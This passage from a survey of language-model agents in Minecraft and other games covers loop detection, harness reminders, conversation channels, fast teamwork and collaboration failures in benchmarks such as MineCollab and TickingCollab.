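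Training sometimes taught models more than the names of actions. In SciWorld, a simulation of science experiments, all four trained models lost points after the renaming but still did better than their untrained versions. In TextCraft, the crafting game, the trained models lost 5.75 points on average after the renaming and the untrained ones lost 5.0. Gu and colleagues suggest that an environment with few actions gives a model enough practice to learn what each one means. MINDcraft has 47 commands, so by this reasoning a model trained on it would be more likely to learn only the names. Renaming all the commands, for example changing !craftRecipe to !makeItem, would show how much of the small Llama model's 0.28 depends on the original wording.

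### ToolPulse: reminders during a run

A harness can intervene when an agent runs into trouble, without training the model or changing its tools. Yang and colleagues built ToolPulse, software that inspects each call before the tool runs and each result before it reaches the model. If it detects one of five problems, it adds a message for the model, and it can block a call that seems to lack a basis.

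They tested it on software repair. Three models each tried to fix 90 bugs in Python, C++ and Java programs, once without help and once with each of four kinds of help, for a total of 1,350 runs. The table shows how many times the agent made a real correction afterwards. For the last three problems, another language model judged whether the alarm was justified and whether the agent had corrected itself, and the counts leave out alarms it did not find justified.

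| Problem | Real corrections |
|---|---|
| Making the same call three times in a row | 20 of 164 |
| Editing a file without having looked at it | 41 of 86 |
| Getting the same error again after changing nothing | 100 of 110 |
| Going through the same sequence of steps three times | 19 of 29 |
| Continuing with very similar steps for a long stretch | 699 of 1,134 |

A short reminder that named the problem worked best overall, leading to a correction in 67.8% of cases, compared with 59.2% for a reminder with fixed advice and 56.1% for advice that a second model wrote for the situation. Putting the reminder and the tool's result into a structured format led to a correction in 52.6%. Fixed advice seemed to work better where the remedy was obvious, such as opening a file before editing it.

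These rates don't show how many corrections the reminders caused, because Yang and colleagues give no matching rates for agents without help. On three occasions in a smaller pilot study, one model without reminders made the same call twice in a row, then moved on by itself.

The reminders made little difference to the repairs, perhaps because an agent can stop repeating an error without knowing what is wrong with the program. Without help, the agents fixed the bug in 101 of 270 runs. With each of the four kinds of help, they fixed it in between 99 and 105, a spread that chance could easily produce.

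Reminders can also hinder an agent. In one pilot task, a testing program was missing. The agent without reminders installed it, but the agent with reminders first tried to write its own substitute and installed the program only after several more errors.

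## Repeated calls and loops

ToolPulse raises an alarm when an agent makes the same call three times in a row, but repeating a call is often sensible. Jill's second attempt at mushroom stew used the same call as the first, and it worked because Jill had picked up a mushroom in between. An agent may also have to check a furnace several times before the iron is ready. A loop is a run of repeated calls or messages that does not advance the task, so recognising one requires some knowledge of what changed between the calls.

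Researchers define loops differently. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, count a step as looping if the agent has already made the same call with the same arguments and received the same result. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, look for the same action in the same observed state. *TIDE* (2026) also counts a series of different actions that ends in the state where it began, such as placing a block and breaking it again.

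No definition of a loop fits every case. In the transcript about the carrot on a stick, Jill's model calls !inventory three times, and the first two replies are identical. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the second call was a loop. But Andy had just announced a carrot, and the unchanged inventory showed that it had not arrived. That was useful information, even though the model misread the reply. The third reply listed both the carrot and the fishing rod.

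### Loops in the Minecraft transcripts

In the transcripts that White and colleagues print, the most persistent habit is calling !startConversation to reach a teammate the agent is already talking to. Refusals of this call appear five times in four transcripts. The command and the teammate's name stay the same, but the agent writes a new message each time, so a program that compared whole calls would find no repetition.

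Needless inventory checks are easier to spot. In the construction transcript, Andy asks another agent what it is carrying. The agent lists eleven kinds of item, then calls !inventory, which returns the same items in the same order. The model had probably read them in the inventory section of its prompt, so the call added only the quantities. Andy then repeats the question word for word, perhaps because the answer had not reached Andy's model.

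The gold nuggets involve two agents. Andy and Jill have to make a golden carrot, which takes a carrot and eight nuggets. Andy gives Jill one nugget and writes that they now have nine. Jill thanks Andy, reports having six, and issues a command to give three back "so we both have some". If both counts are right, the nuggets moved like this:

| | Andy | Jill |
|---|---|---|
| Before the gift | 4 | 5 |
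| After the gift | 3 | 6 |
| After the return | 6 | 3 |

The agents had enough nuggets between them throughout, but never in one inventory. Andy also tried to craft a gold ingot, which takes nine nuggets and isn't needed for the carrot. White and colleagues print only one gift and one return, so the exchange may have ended there. If it continued, comparing calls would be a poor way to detect the loop, because the giver and the number of nuggets change. It would be more useful to track the most nuggets either agent holds, which stays at six when the carrot requires eight.

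Andy's second search for sugar cane is harder to judge. It widened the range from 64 to 128 blocks, which covers four times the area, and MINDcraft's cooking prompt recommends trying 64, 128 and 256. The search was therefore reasonable given what Andy knew, although no range would have found sugar cane that Bob was carrying. But it came too late, because the harness had already reported that the task was over with a score of 0, and it returned the same message after the search. A harness that stopped calling the model at the end of a task would have prevented the late search.

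### Four days in the AI Village

Agents can also get stuck without repeating any call exactly. In the AI Village project, language-model agents share a chatroom and pursue goals that its organisers set. From 23 to 26 June 2026, sixteen agents tried to beat the hardest games they could without code or solvers. According to AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026), GPT-5.1 spent the event following the walls of the first level of Hack, an old dungeon game, and never found the stairs down. AI Digest lists 16 agent hours for the event, so the search was much shorter than four full days. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the account, which comes with a warning about possible inaccuracies.

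Following a wall leads out of many mazes, but it fails if the wall forms a closed ring. It can also miss doors in Hack, which hides some until the player searches for them. A harness could have counted the squares GPT-5.1 saw for the first time. Once a few hundred moves pass with no new squares, following the wall will not reveal any more.

Another agent, DeepSeek-V3.2, could not see the game screens and had to look for text-based games. Instead of playing, it wrote elaborate "protocols" for the other agents' games, and an automated system reminded it six times to act towards its goal. AI Digest describes most of this advice as noise, though one teammate said a protocol had led it to check its inventory and notice a missing satchel.

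Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly posted the same request for help for most of the second day because its computer had frozen. Asking for help was about the only useful thing it could still do, although the repetition resembles a loop. GPT-5.2 passed the request on, and an administrator eventually came.

After nine sessions of the text adventure *Enchanter*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked out that a character it needed to make progress always walked north, whatever the instructions, and it switched to another game on its own.

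### How often agents repeat themselves

Many experiments use Pokémon, but few count repetitions. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports that models without a harness made effectively no progress in Pokémon Emerald. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in dialogue, but the paper gives no rates for these failures. Getting stuck in dialogue is easy because the button that advances a conversation also starts one, so an agent that keeps pressing it in front of a character can repeat the same conversation forever.

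*PokeRL* (2026) gives rates for Pokémon Red, but for an agent trained by reinforcement learning rather than a language model. In *PokeGym*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose two measures for agents that see only images of a Pokémon game: the share of movement steps that leave the character where it was, and how often the step after such a failure moves the character. A Minecraft harness could compute both from Mineflayer's coordinates.

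Board games give more reliable counts because a program can check every move. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) tested 12 language models on Chinese chess endgames. In one setting, the models saw the board once and then received only the moves. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) tested two very small models on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Connect Four and Othello. Outside games, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports figures for two agents that repeated calls.

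| Agents and tasks | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning agent, Pokémon Red (*PokeRL*) | Episodes with too many visits to one tile or too many repeated patterns | 41.2%, or 4.7% with measures against loops |
| 12 language models, Chinese chess without board updates (Chai and colleagues) | Rejected moves as a share of all calls | 33.3% in failed trials, 6.7% in successful ones |
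| Two small language models, three board and puzzle games (Gumaan) | Failed moves that exactly repeat an earlier failed move | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B, tasks with many tool calls (Chen and colleagues) | Tasks with at least one repeated call and result | 29.0% with the full history, 57.3% with summaries |
| Two language-model agents, tasks outside games (*Improving Methodologies*) | Samples with the same call three or more turns in a row | 12.4% and 28.9% |

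These figures are not comparable. Rejected chess moves may each be a new mistake, not a repeated one, while Chen and colleagues' figure counts any task with at least one repeated call. Models also differ widely within a single study. Chai and colleagues found that Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 recovered from under 5% of their rejected moves without board updates, while four others, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, recovered from at least 88%. None of the studies measures how often current models loop in Minecraft.

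Runs with loops fail more often. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.69 between loops and success. Across six models that Chen and colleagues tested, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. But a hard task could cause both the loop and the failure.

Chen and colleagues' training experiment is a better test of whether loops cause tasks to fail. For each looping call, they trained the model to prefer the next different, non-looping call in the same run. For Qwen3-8B, the share of tasks with loops fell from 57.3% to 6.1% and the average number of steps from 15.0 to 4.7. Its success rate hardly changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%, so its loops had mostly wasted steps on tasks it could not do anyway. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the share of tasks with loops fell from 38.5% to 12.9%, and the success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

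### Why a loop keeps going

A model chooses its next call from the history h alone. After a failed call a with the reply o, the history becomes h′ = h + a + o. If the reply does not change the model's picture of the situation, the call that seemed best before will probably seem best again. Suppose the model repeats the call with probability p each time. The run of identical calls then has an average length of

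1 / (1 − p)

which is two calls for p = 0.5 and ten for p = 0.9. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent has to count groups of servers on a grid. It searches for an unvisited server three times and gets the same coordinates each time, because it never marks the server as visited. Each reply is correct, but nothing in it points to the missing step. MINDcraft's refusal of !startConversation has the same weakness.

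The failed call also stays in the history, where the model may imitate it. Gumaan measured this effect by comparing the probability of a failed move before the attempt, in context C, with its probability after the harness had recorded the move and the error message:

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C + record)

A useful record of a failed move makes the model less likely to repeat it, which gives a positive G. Across eight small models, G instead averaged −1.38 per token of the move, so each token became about four times as likely. The increase was almost the same when Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral "Move received.", which shows that it came from writing the move down rather than from reporting the failure.

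However, Gumaan had chosen most of those moves by altering correct ones, and the models would rarely have played them. The record of the failure did help with moves that a model already gave a probability above 30%. The failing move was the models' most probable output in 91% of these cases before the attempt and in 38% afterwards. An agent's real mistakes are mostly moves that it gave a high probability, so the record of a failure usually reduces repetition without eliminating it. The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and larger ones may read error messages better.

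Context compaction can remove the record of a call. Chen and colleagues took 300 histories from Qwen3-8B's runs and made two versions of each, one with the latest completed call and its result and one without. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. MINDcraft's 500-character summaries leave little room for a list of failed attempts, so an agent could easily retry one after about 15 steps. Missing records don't explain every repeat, since a quarter of Qwen3-8B's runs with compaction on repeated a call that still appeared verbatim in the input.

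A loop can also start outside the model, when an old action keeps running. If an old program and a new one both steer the same character, as happened to the Gemini agents before they wrote their stop counter, the agent may see that the character has not arrived and send the same program again. MINDcraft's !followPlayer command also keeps running, so two agents that follow each other may both stand still, each waiting for the other to move.

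### A simple loop detector

A harness can detect many loops by counting how often the agent has made the same call in the same situation:

```
count ← empty table

before each call:
    key ← (command,
           IMPORTANT_ARGUMENTS(command, arguments),
           RELEVANT_STATE(command, state))

    if count[key] ≥ 2:
        do not run the call
        tell the agent it has tried this twice in this situation
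    else:
        count[key] ← count[key] + 1
        run the call
```

The limit of two comes from Yu and colleagues, whose detector works in much the same way. The difficult part is choosing what to compare. If the key includes the time or the length of the history, no situation ever recurs. If it leaves out the inventory, the detector cannot tell Jill's two attempts at the stew apart. Reasonable choices for four MINDcraft commands would be:

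| Command | Arguments to compare | State to compare |
|---|---|---|
| !craftRecipe | Item and number | Inventory, nearby crafting table |
| !startConversation | Player, but not the message | Current conversation partner |
| !searchForBlock | Block and range | Character's position |
| !viewChest | None | Character's position and inventory |

In her conversation with Andy, Jill calls !startConversation twice with different messages, and the harness refuses both calls. Both have the key (startConversation, Andy_0, already talking to Andy_0), so the count is now two. The detector stops a third call and can add a note that Jill should write without a command. It should still deliver the third message, since the refused calls apparently delivered theirs.

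An agent can be stuck in a loop without making the same call twice in a row. Yu and colleagues show an agent in ALFWorld, the household environment, that has to put a cool tomato in a microwave. It has put the tomato in without cooling it first, and now cycles through examining, opening and closing the microwave. An alarm for three identical calls in a row would not detect this loop. Yu and colleagues' detector stops the third attempt to examine the closed microwave, and a language model takes over for two actions, opening the door and taking the tomato out. The original agent then finishes the task at step 34. Without this intervention, it continued until the 100-step limit.

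Suppose Andy is waiting beside a chest for Bob to deliver milk. Andy calls !viewChest at the start and again after 20 seconds, and the chest is empty both times. Bob puts the milk in after 35 seconds. At 40 seconds Andy calls !viewChest again. This call would have shown the milk, but the detector blocks it because Andy's position and inventory have not changed and Andy's harness has not observed the change in the chest.

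Returning the old result would be worse still, because the agent would read that the chest is empty even after a delivery. Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that returns old results, though on tasks where little changes unless the agent acts. In Minecraft, the counts of repeated queries should expire after perhaps 30 seconds, or whenever a teammate sends a message. Some needless queries would get through, but each would use only one model call, whereas missing a delivery can make the whole task fail.

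### Blocking, limits, notes and reminders

Blocking a call does not lead the agent to a better one. With Chen and colleagues' blocker, Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without it, and its success rate stayed at about 25%. When Gumaan banned moves that had failed before, exact repeats fell to 3% or less, but the models replaced them with other illegal moves, and 79% of all moves were still illegal, down from 81%.

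Yu and colleagues had more success with blocking. Their main agent uses Jev, a fast model that scores a list of possible actions instead of writing text. When they replaced a repeated action with Jev's next choice, the agent's success rate rose from 77.6% to 88.8% in ALFWorld and from 39% to 62% in a navigation game. The list contains only actions that the environment accepts, so the next choice is at least possible. MINDcraft's agents have no such list, so their results with blocking would probably be closer to Gumaan's.

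A time limit on each action stops a character that keeps pushing against a fence, but it doesn't help with a refused !startConversation, which ends immediately each time. A limit on the whole task ends any loop, but only when time runs out. Cancelling an action with !stop helps if old code is still controlling the character, but the model may then choose the same action again. MINDcraft's !clearChat, which erases the chat history, could make repetition worse. In Gumaan's games, restoring the position and deleting the failed attempt raised exact repeats from 72% to 94% of failed moves.

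The evidence that keeping notes on failed attempts reduces looping is weak. Chen and colleagues tried several summaries that listed past calls or attempts, and between 52.0% and 62.7% of runs still looped, about as many as with an ordinary summary. In Gumaan's games, an instruction not to repeat failed moves made almost no difference (71% with it, 72% without). Notes may help more if they record why an attempt failed and what would have to change, such as "no sugar cane on the ground, ask who has some", but neither study tested such notes in an open-ended game.

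Reminders from outside have the advantage of arriving at the right moment. Yang and colleagues show a coding agent that runs the same search three times, reads a reminder and switches to running tests. Their agents also usually corrected themselves after a justified alarm about a longer detour. But the six reminders DeepSeek received in the AI Village to act on its goal can't have had much lasting effect. They didn't include a suggested action.

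Handing control to a more capable model gave the best results. Yu and colleagues' agent averaged 98.6% in ALFWorld and 99.1% in the navigation game across seven language models that took over for two actions at a time, well above its results with blocking. In a cooking game it averaged 84.1%, about ten points less than the same language models playing alone. Some actions in that game cannot be undone, so an agent may already have ruined an ingredient by the time it has repeated itself twice.

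## Conversation commands: who can speak to whom, and when

MINDcraft refuses !startConversation commands that break its rules about speech. Minecraft's own chat shows each message to everyone on the server, but a MINDcraft agent starts a conversation with one teammate at a time.

Speech is an action, though it differs from digging or crafting. Digging changes the state of the game, s, while a message changes what other agents read. When an agent sends a message m at time t, the harness does the following for every agent j in a set of recipients R:

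hⱼ ← hⱼ + m, at time t + dⱼ

Here hⱼ is the history of agent j and dⱼ is the delay before the message enters it. The interface largely determines R and d. A clear message is of little use if it goes to the wrong teammate or arrives too late.

### MINDcraft's conversation manager

MINDcraft's conversation manager applies these rules. An agent starts a conversation with !startConversation, which takes a teammate's name and a first message, and ends it with !endConversation. In between, the agent needs no command to speak, because the harness passes its text to its partner. An agent that receives a message can answer it, ignore it, do something else or talk to another agent.

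The manager also pauses a conversation while both partners are carrying out actions and slows it while only one is, according to White and colleagues. Without these delays, messages could get far ahead of the actions they discuss. If Andy needs 30 seconds to collect six logs and each reply takes three seconds, the two agents could exchange ten messages before Andy has all the logs.

The pause may also explain why Jill's seven commands in the bookshelf task reached Andy as a single message, if the manager held them back while Andy was busy.

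Useful warnings may also be delayed. Suppose Andy writes "I'm taking the last milk" and goes to the chest while Jill is already walking there for the same milk. Because both are acting, Jill's model may not receive the message until her trip is over.

### Five agents and two conversations

A team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, or ten for five agents. Each conversation is limited to two agents, so a team of five can hold at most two conversations at once. While both are running, the fifth agent has nobody to talk to.

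Suppose Andy finds the only chest with milk and the other four need to know. Each conversation can inform one more agent, so the team needs four. The fastest schedule has three rounds:

1. Andy tells Bob.
2. Andy tells Jill, while Bob tells Sally.
3. One of these four tells the fifth agent.

The number of agents who know the news can at most double in each round, so it takes at least log₂ n rounds, rounded up, to reach all n agents. To achieve this minimum, Bob has to realise that Sally hasn't heard the news and end one conversation to start another. If Andy tells everyone itself, spreading the news takes four rounds.

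Sharing information through two-way conversations takes longer if every agent has something to report, such as its inventory, than if only one does. Mathematicians call this the gossip problem. For n agents, where n is at least four, the smallest number of conversations after which everyone knows everything is 2n − 4, or six for a team of five. In a group chat, five messages would be enough, one from each agent.

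White and colleagues write that their pairwise system scales well to larger teams because agents can switch between conversations, but scores in their tests fall sharply as teams grow. The prompt for the four-agent cooking task includes a reminder to talk to every teammate and instructions for ending one conversation and starting the next.

Even in that successful run, Bob may not have heard that the golden apple was ready. Bob tells Jill that it will keep the rabbit stew until Sally has finished the apple. Sally then tells Jill that the apple is ready, and Jill goes to deliver the bread, but the printed history contains no message from Jill passing the news to Bob. Sally may have told Bob, since Sally already knew about the stew.

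The failed cake shows what can happen when information stays within pairs. Andy asks Jill for an egg and the sugar cane that Bob has. Bob ends its conversation with Andy and asks Jill to give Andy these items. Jill tells Andy that it has no sugar cane and thinks Andy has it. Andy replies that it thought Jill was collecting the sugar cane. In its only message to Bob during this exchange, Andy demands a baked potato.

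In a group chat, Bob would have seen both teammates say they had no sugar cane, which would have been a good reason to check its own inventory. Bob might still not have checked, since it had just asked Jill for an item it was carrying.

### Group chat, direct messages and shared notes

Talking in pairs saves model calls. In MINDcraft, a message to four teammates could trigger four model calls, and if each teammate replied to the whole group, the replies could trigger 16 more. With a 4,000-token prompt for each call, these 20 calls would use 80,000 input tokens.

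The Gemini agents that killed the Ender Dragon avoided this problem because they received chat only with the output of their next program. Faldor and colleagues report that the four agents sent between 47 and 79 messages each. But each agent ran a program only about every 2 minutes and 20 seconds on average. A message sent at a random moment would therefore have taken at least 70 seconds on average to arrive, which is acceptable for sharing a chest's location but too slow for warning another agent about a creeper.

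In *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft*, Yi, Wang and colleagues (2026) relaxed MINDcraft's one-to-one rule so that each of their agents could message several others. Each reply from the model contains a plan and a list of messages, each with a named recipient. If every agent writes to every other, a round among n agents has n(n − 1) messages, or 20 for five agents and 56 for eight. Yi and colleagues found that messages and model calls increased rapidly with team size.

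Speech can also have a limited range. *Project Sid* (2024), a technical report by the developer Altera.AL, describes Minecraft societies in which agents hear only those nearby. In a simulation with 500 agents, 20 were priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion, and tried to convert the rest. The number of agents using the religion's vocabulary was still rising after two hours.

The same report calls pairwise communication a slow and lossy way to steer a large society, and tests written laws instead. In one experiment, 25 agents lived under a 20% tax while three "influencers" campaigned for or against it. The campaigns affected how the agents voted on changes to the law, but the agents still paid about 20%. After one vote cut the rate to between 5% and 10%, they paid 9%. When the researchers kept the law unchanged regardless of what the agents wanted, payments stayed the same. A shared text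 can evidently guide many agents at once, but these agents also received a signal whenever tax was due, whereas ordinary shared notes have no effect until an agent opens them.

| Channel | Who receives a message | When | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINDcraft conversation | One teammate | Soon, unless the agents are acting | Repeating news to each teammate |
| Chat in the Gemini team | All teammates | With their next program's output | Delay |
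| Direct messages | The teammates named | At their next decision | Many messages in large teams |
| Speech with a limited range | Agents nearby | While they are in range | Travel to reach the others |
| Shared notes | Anyone who opens them | Whenever they next look | Looking things up and removing old entries |

### Saying one thing and doing another

Even when a message arrives promptly, it may not match what the sender does. *Project Sid* describes an agent, Abby, that uses one model call for chat and another for actions. When another agent, Bob, asks Abby for a pickaxe, the chat call produces "Sure thing!" but the action call chooses to explore. Bob may then try to mine with a pickaxe it never received.

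The simplest way to keep an agent's speech consistent with its actions is to produce both in one model call. MINDcraft does this, but its agents sometimes promise an action without including the command for it. Altera.AL argues that this approach becomes impractical when an agent must also control its gaze, facial expression and separate parts of its body. A single call also delays quick replies until slow planning is finished.

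Altera.AL's alternative is an architecture called PIANO, short for "Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration". Ten modules, including memory, talking, setting goals and carrying out skills, run at the same time and at different speeds. All of them read from and write to a shared record called the Agent State. Some modules use language models, while fast reflexes use small neural networks that are not language models.

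A module called the Cognitive Controller makes the high-level decisions. If Abby used PIANO, Bob's request would go through these steps:

1. The request enters Abby's Agent State.
2. A filter, which Altera.AL calls a bottleneck, selects the information that the controller will receive. The developers can set it so that social information always gets through.
3. The controller decides, for example, to keep exploring.
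4. It sends this decision to the other modules. The talking module then writes something like "Sorry, I'm exploring", and the skill module makes Abby explore.

PIANO makes Abby's words agree with the controller's decision, but she may be unable to carry that decision out. If the controller chooses to hand over a pickaxe that Abby doesn't have, the talking module may still promise it to Bob. The action awareness module compares an action's expected result with the observed one and can correct Abby's picture of the situation, but Bob may already have read the promise.

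*Project Sid* does not measure how often speech and action agree. Its agents collected more kinds of item with action awareness than without it, and with the full architecture they averaged 17 kinds in half an hour. The comparisons remove action awareness, the social modules, or everything except memory, skills and the controller. Every version tested includes the controller, so the comparisons can't show how much the controller helps.

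### TickingCollab: teamwork against the clock

In the cooking and crafting tasks, a slow conversation mostly wastes time. Yi and colleagues built TickingCollab to test teams whose surroundings change while they talk. It has three kinds of task:

- In "Prepare for a crisis", agents find out whether lava, water or snow is coming, gather suitable blocks and build a shelter. Wood is a poor choice against lava because it burns.
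- In "Mine vanishing blocks", they collect set amounts of several materials, but the blocks disappear after a while.
- In "Raid a boss", they fight a strong monster that keeps calling in weaker ones.

The agents differ in speed, health, tools and how far they can see, so a slow agent with good sight might scout while a fast one fetches stone. GPT-5.1 generated 750 set-ups, and a program kept the 634 that looked feasible.

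Yi and colleagues tested two ways of organising a team. In the centralised version, one model receives every agent's observations and writes all the plans, so the agents don't talk to each other. In the distributed version, each agent plans for itself and negotiates with the others. It sends a proposal, waits, and reads the answers before acting. Under the prompt's rules, silence after a reasonable wait counts as agreement, and agents can skip the negotiation during an attack or when blocks are about to vanish.

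Each version played in real time and also with the game paused whenever a model was working. For comparison, a conventional program with hand-written rules planned for the whole team. Yi and colleagues call it the oracle because it received information that the agents had to discover, such as the type and direction of the flood or every new block as it appeared. These are the success rates with GPT-5.1:

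| | Crisis | Vanishing blocks | Boss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to failure | 44 s | 33 s | 25 s |
| Oracle | 91% | 80% | 59% |
| Centralised, game paused | 42% | 62% | 28% |
| Centralised, real time | 15% | 5% | 6% |
| Distributed, game paused | 24% | 54% | 40% |
| Distributed, real time | 2% | 0% | 3% |

The time to failure is how long the agents have before the flood arrives, the shortest-lived blocks disappear or the monsters could kill the whole team. A model call took about 20 seconds on average. Negotiation needs at least three calls in a row, for the proposal, the answer and the decision, so agreeing on a plan takes about a minute, and by then the flood has usually arrived. A central planner needs only one call, but it has to wait for every agent to finish before it plans again, which leaves the faster agents idle.

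Pausing the game removes the effect of this latency and raises the centralised team's success on vanishing blocks from 5% to 62%, so slow replies caused most of its real-time failures there. Even with the game paused, waiting for teammates during negotiation uses up some of a task's limited steps.

The remaining gap to the oracle could come from its better information, its hand-written planning rules for these tasks, or both. Giving the central language model the same information would help to separate these causes. The oracle's performance is not an upper limit, because its rules don't guarantee the best plan.

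Centralised planning did better than negotiation in most of the paused tests, but GPT-5.1 did better against the boss when each agent planned for itself. DeepSeek-R1, the other model in the study, did better against the boss with centralised planning, with 37% for the centralised team and 29% for the distributed one. Both models are now old, and a faster model could improve the real-time scores without communicating any better.

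### Deciding whether to ask for help

Jian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Coordination for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration in Minecraft Game*, try to save time by having agents talk less often. They argue that agents tend to ask for help with problems they could solve alone, which also interrupts their teammates. Their harness gives each agent a private record of its inventory, task, position, current problem and recent confirmed results. A separate public board holds fixed-format requests and answers, such as REQUEST_MATERIAL or CANNOT_SUPPLY.

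When an agent is stuck, simple rules settle the obvious cases. For the rest, the harness computes a score from five features, each rated from 0 to 3:

S = 4C + 2R + 2I − 2L − H

- C is how much of the building depends on the blocked step.
- R is how easily a teammate could help.
- I is how far the delay would affect the rest of the work.
- L is how easily the agent could solve the problem alone.
- H is higher if earlier requests about the problem failed.

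The score runs from −9 to 24. Under Jian and colleagues' thresholds, the agent works alone at 4 or below and asks for help at 8 or above. From 5 to 7, a separate model call decides between the two, based on a short summary of the problem.

Suppose an agent lacks planks for a wall but has logs and a crafting table, and a teammate nearby has spare planks. With C = 1, R = 2, I = 0, L = 2 and H = 0, the score is 4, so the agent makes the planks itself. In the paper's example of a serious problem, an agent lacks a redstone repeater (an electrical part), with C = 3, I = 3 and L = 0. Jian and colleagues place this case in the middle range, but under their final weights it scores at least 15 whatever R and H are, so the agent should ask for help without the extra model call.

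They tested the method on 200 building episodes with two or three agents. The first row below is MINDcraft, which they say lets agents broadcast freely. White and colleagues instead describe its conversations as one-to-one, though this makes no difference in the 120 episodes with only two agents. "Success" means how closely the finished building matches the blueprint.

| Version | Success | Steps | Messages |
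|---|---|---|---|
| MINDcraft | 21.5% | 184 | 78 |
| Private and public records, no gate | 23.3% | 172 | 66 |
| With rules | 27.5% | 156 | 51 |
| With rules and score | 31.4% | 141 | 14 |
| With rules, score and model decision | 32.8% | 134 | 11 |

The score accounts for most of the drop in messages, and the extra model call adds little. Sending every problem to that model instead lowered success to 30.5%. The full method also raised the success rate of VillagerAgent, a system with a central planner, from 22.0% to 34.6%.

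Fewer messages may not be the main reason for the better buildings. The method also includes a recovery routine that tries crafting, smelting and collecting in turn, which could help even an agent that never talks. The harness also uses data on how resources are spread across the team to compute R, and agents would otherwise have to ask for some of that data. Jian and colleagues designed the episodes around the decisions that their method makes. In a quarter of them, the agent can solve the problem alone, and in another quarter, the request for help always fails. On MINDcraft's standard building tasks, the gain was smaller, from 31.1% to 35.7%.

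After a refusal, the harness imposes a cooldown during which the agent can't ask about that kind of problem and has to try to solve it alone. This prevents endless requests, but it could have hurt Andy in the cake task. Jill would have answered CANNOT_SUPPLY, and Andy would have searched for sugar cane on the ground while Bob still had it. A cooldown that applied only to requests to Jill would have let Andy ask Bob.

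## Teamwork: sharing items, plans and space

The transcripts with Andy, Jill and Bob come from MineCollab, the benchmark that White and colleagues built on MINDcraft to measure how well agents work together. Its tasks divide materials, recipes and tools among the agents on a team.

### How MineCollab divides a task

In a cooking task, the agents start on a randomly generated farm with crops, animals, a crafting table, a furnace, a smoker and a chest of harder-to-find ingredients such as milk. They must make several dishes, and in the printed examples one agent must end up with all the food. Any agent could gather the ingredients for any dish, so the main difficulty is dividing the work. Two agents may both make the rabbit stew, or one may use up the only milk while the other is collecting eggs for a cake.

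A harder version called Hell's Kitchen also divides the recipes among the agents. An agent might have to bake a cake when its prompt has only the recipe for baked potatoes and the cake recipe is in its teammate's prompt.

In a crafting task, the team has to make an item such as a bookshelf or a compass from materials that the agents hold separately. Sometimes the harness also blocks an agent's access to the crafting plan. This division doesn't always force the agents to cooperate. In the example task in the paper's appendix, one agent starts with a wooden pickaxe and the other with a wooden axe, and they have to make a stone pickaxe. The first agent could do this alone by mining stone with its pickaxe and breaking trees with its bare hands.

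In a construction task, two agents receive the blueprint of a building, but neither has all the materials or the tools to work with them. One may be able to handle only stone and the other only wood. They have ten minutes, plus five for each added level of room complexity.

White and colleagues score cooking and crafting as all or nothing, so a team that makes two of three dishes gets 0, the same as a team that does nothing. They score construction between 0 and 1, based on how closely the building matches the blueprint. The test set has 90 cooking, 100 crafting and 30 construction tasks.

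### Two agents do better than five

These are the average scores of the three large models in the study:

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting | 17% | 47% | 16% |
| Cooking | 40% | 64% | 36% |
| Construction | 31% | 36% | 19% |

Claude's lead was largest in crafting, where it finished nearly three times as many tasks as the other two models. In construction it was only five points ahead of GPT-4o. All three models date from 2024, and current ones would probably score higher.

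In both cooking and crafting, scores fell from as high as 90% with two agents to below 30% with five, even though more agents should in principle finish sooner by working in parallel. White and colleagues did not try larger teams on construction because running the commercial models would have cost too much.

Some of the fall in cooking may come from the scoring. Larger teams seem to get more dishes to make, since the printed task for two agents has two dishes and those for three and four agents have three. Suppose that a team finishes each dish with the same probability p, independently of the others, and that two agents complete a two-dish meal 90% of the time. Then p² = 0.9, so p is about 0.95, and a five-dish meal would succeed with probability

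p⁵ ≈ 0.77

This is still far above 30%, so the rest of the drop must have other causes, such as agents waiting for the same furnace, taking each other's ingredients or failing to pass on information.

### Who has the sugar cane, the coal and the recipe

In the failed cake run, Andy kept asking Jill for sugar cane that Bob was carrying. Andy's summarised memory already contains this mistake when the printed conversation begins, listing the sugar cane and an egg as things to get from Jill.

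The team may have been confused about the other dishes too. White and colleagues write that Andy had made the baked potato and that Jill was responsible for the bread, but Andy's memory attributes the bread to Bob and records him as still working on the potato. Andy then demands the potato from Bob, which would make no sense if Andy had baked it.

Two agents, Andy and Jill, failed to craft a campfire because Andy didn't ask Jill for coal. Andy had the crafting plan and 32 sticks, and Jill had the coal. Andy wrote that with its sticks and Jill's coal "we can craft a campfire", which was true but didn't ask Jill to do anything. Jill couldn't see the plan and took the message to mean that they still had to make charcoal, so both agents went looking for materials they didn't need. Jill could have handed over the coal if asked, even without knowing the plan, or worked out that coal was enough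 if the plan had been visible.

In a compass task, Jill had the plan and knew that a compass takes four iron ingots. The team failed because Andy thought two were enough.

The researchers chose these runs as illustrations, and all of them used either Llama 3.3 70B or a model that White and colleagues don't name. The runs show how a team can fail even when its members already have everything it needs, but nobody has counted how often each kind of failure occurs.

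### One agent builds, another demolishes

Agents building in the same space can destroy each other's work. White and colleagues often saw one agent place a layer of stone blocks and the others remove it completely. They link this to memory, because it happened more often as the buildings became more complex and the agents had more to keep track of.

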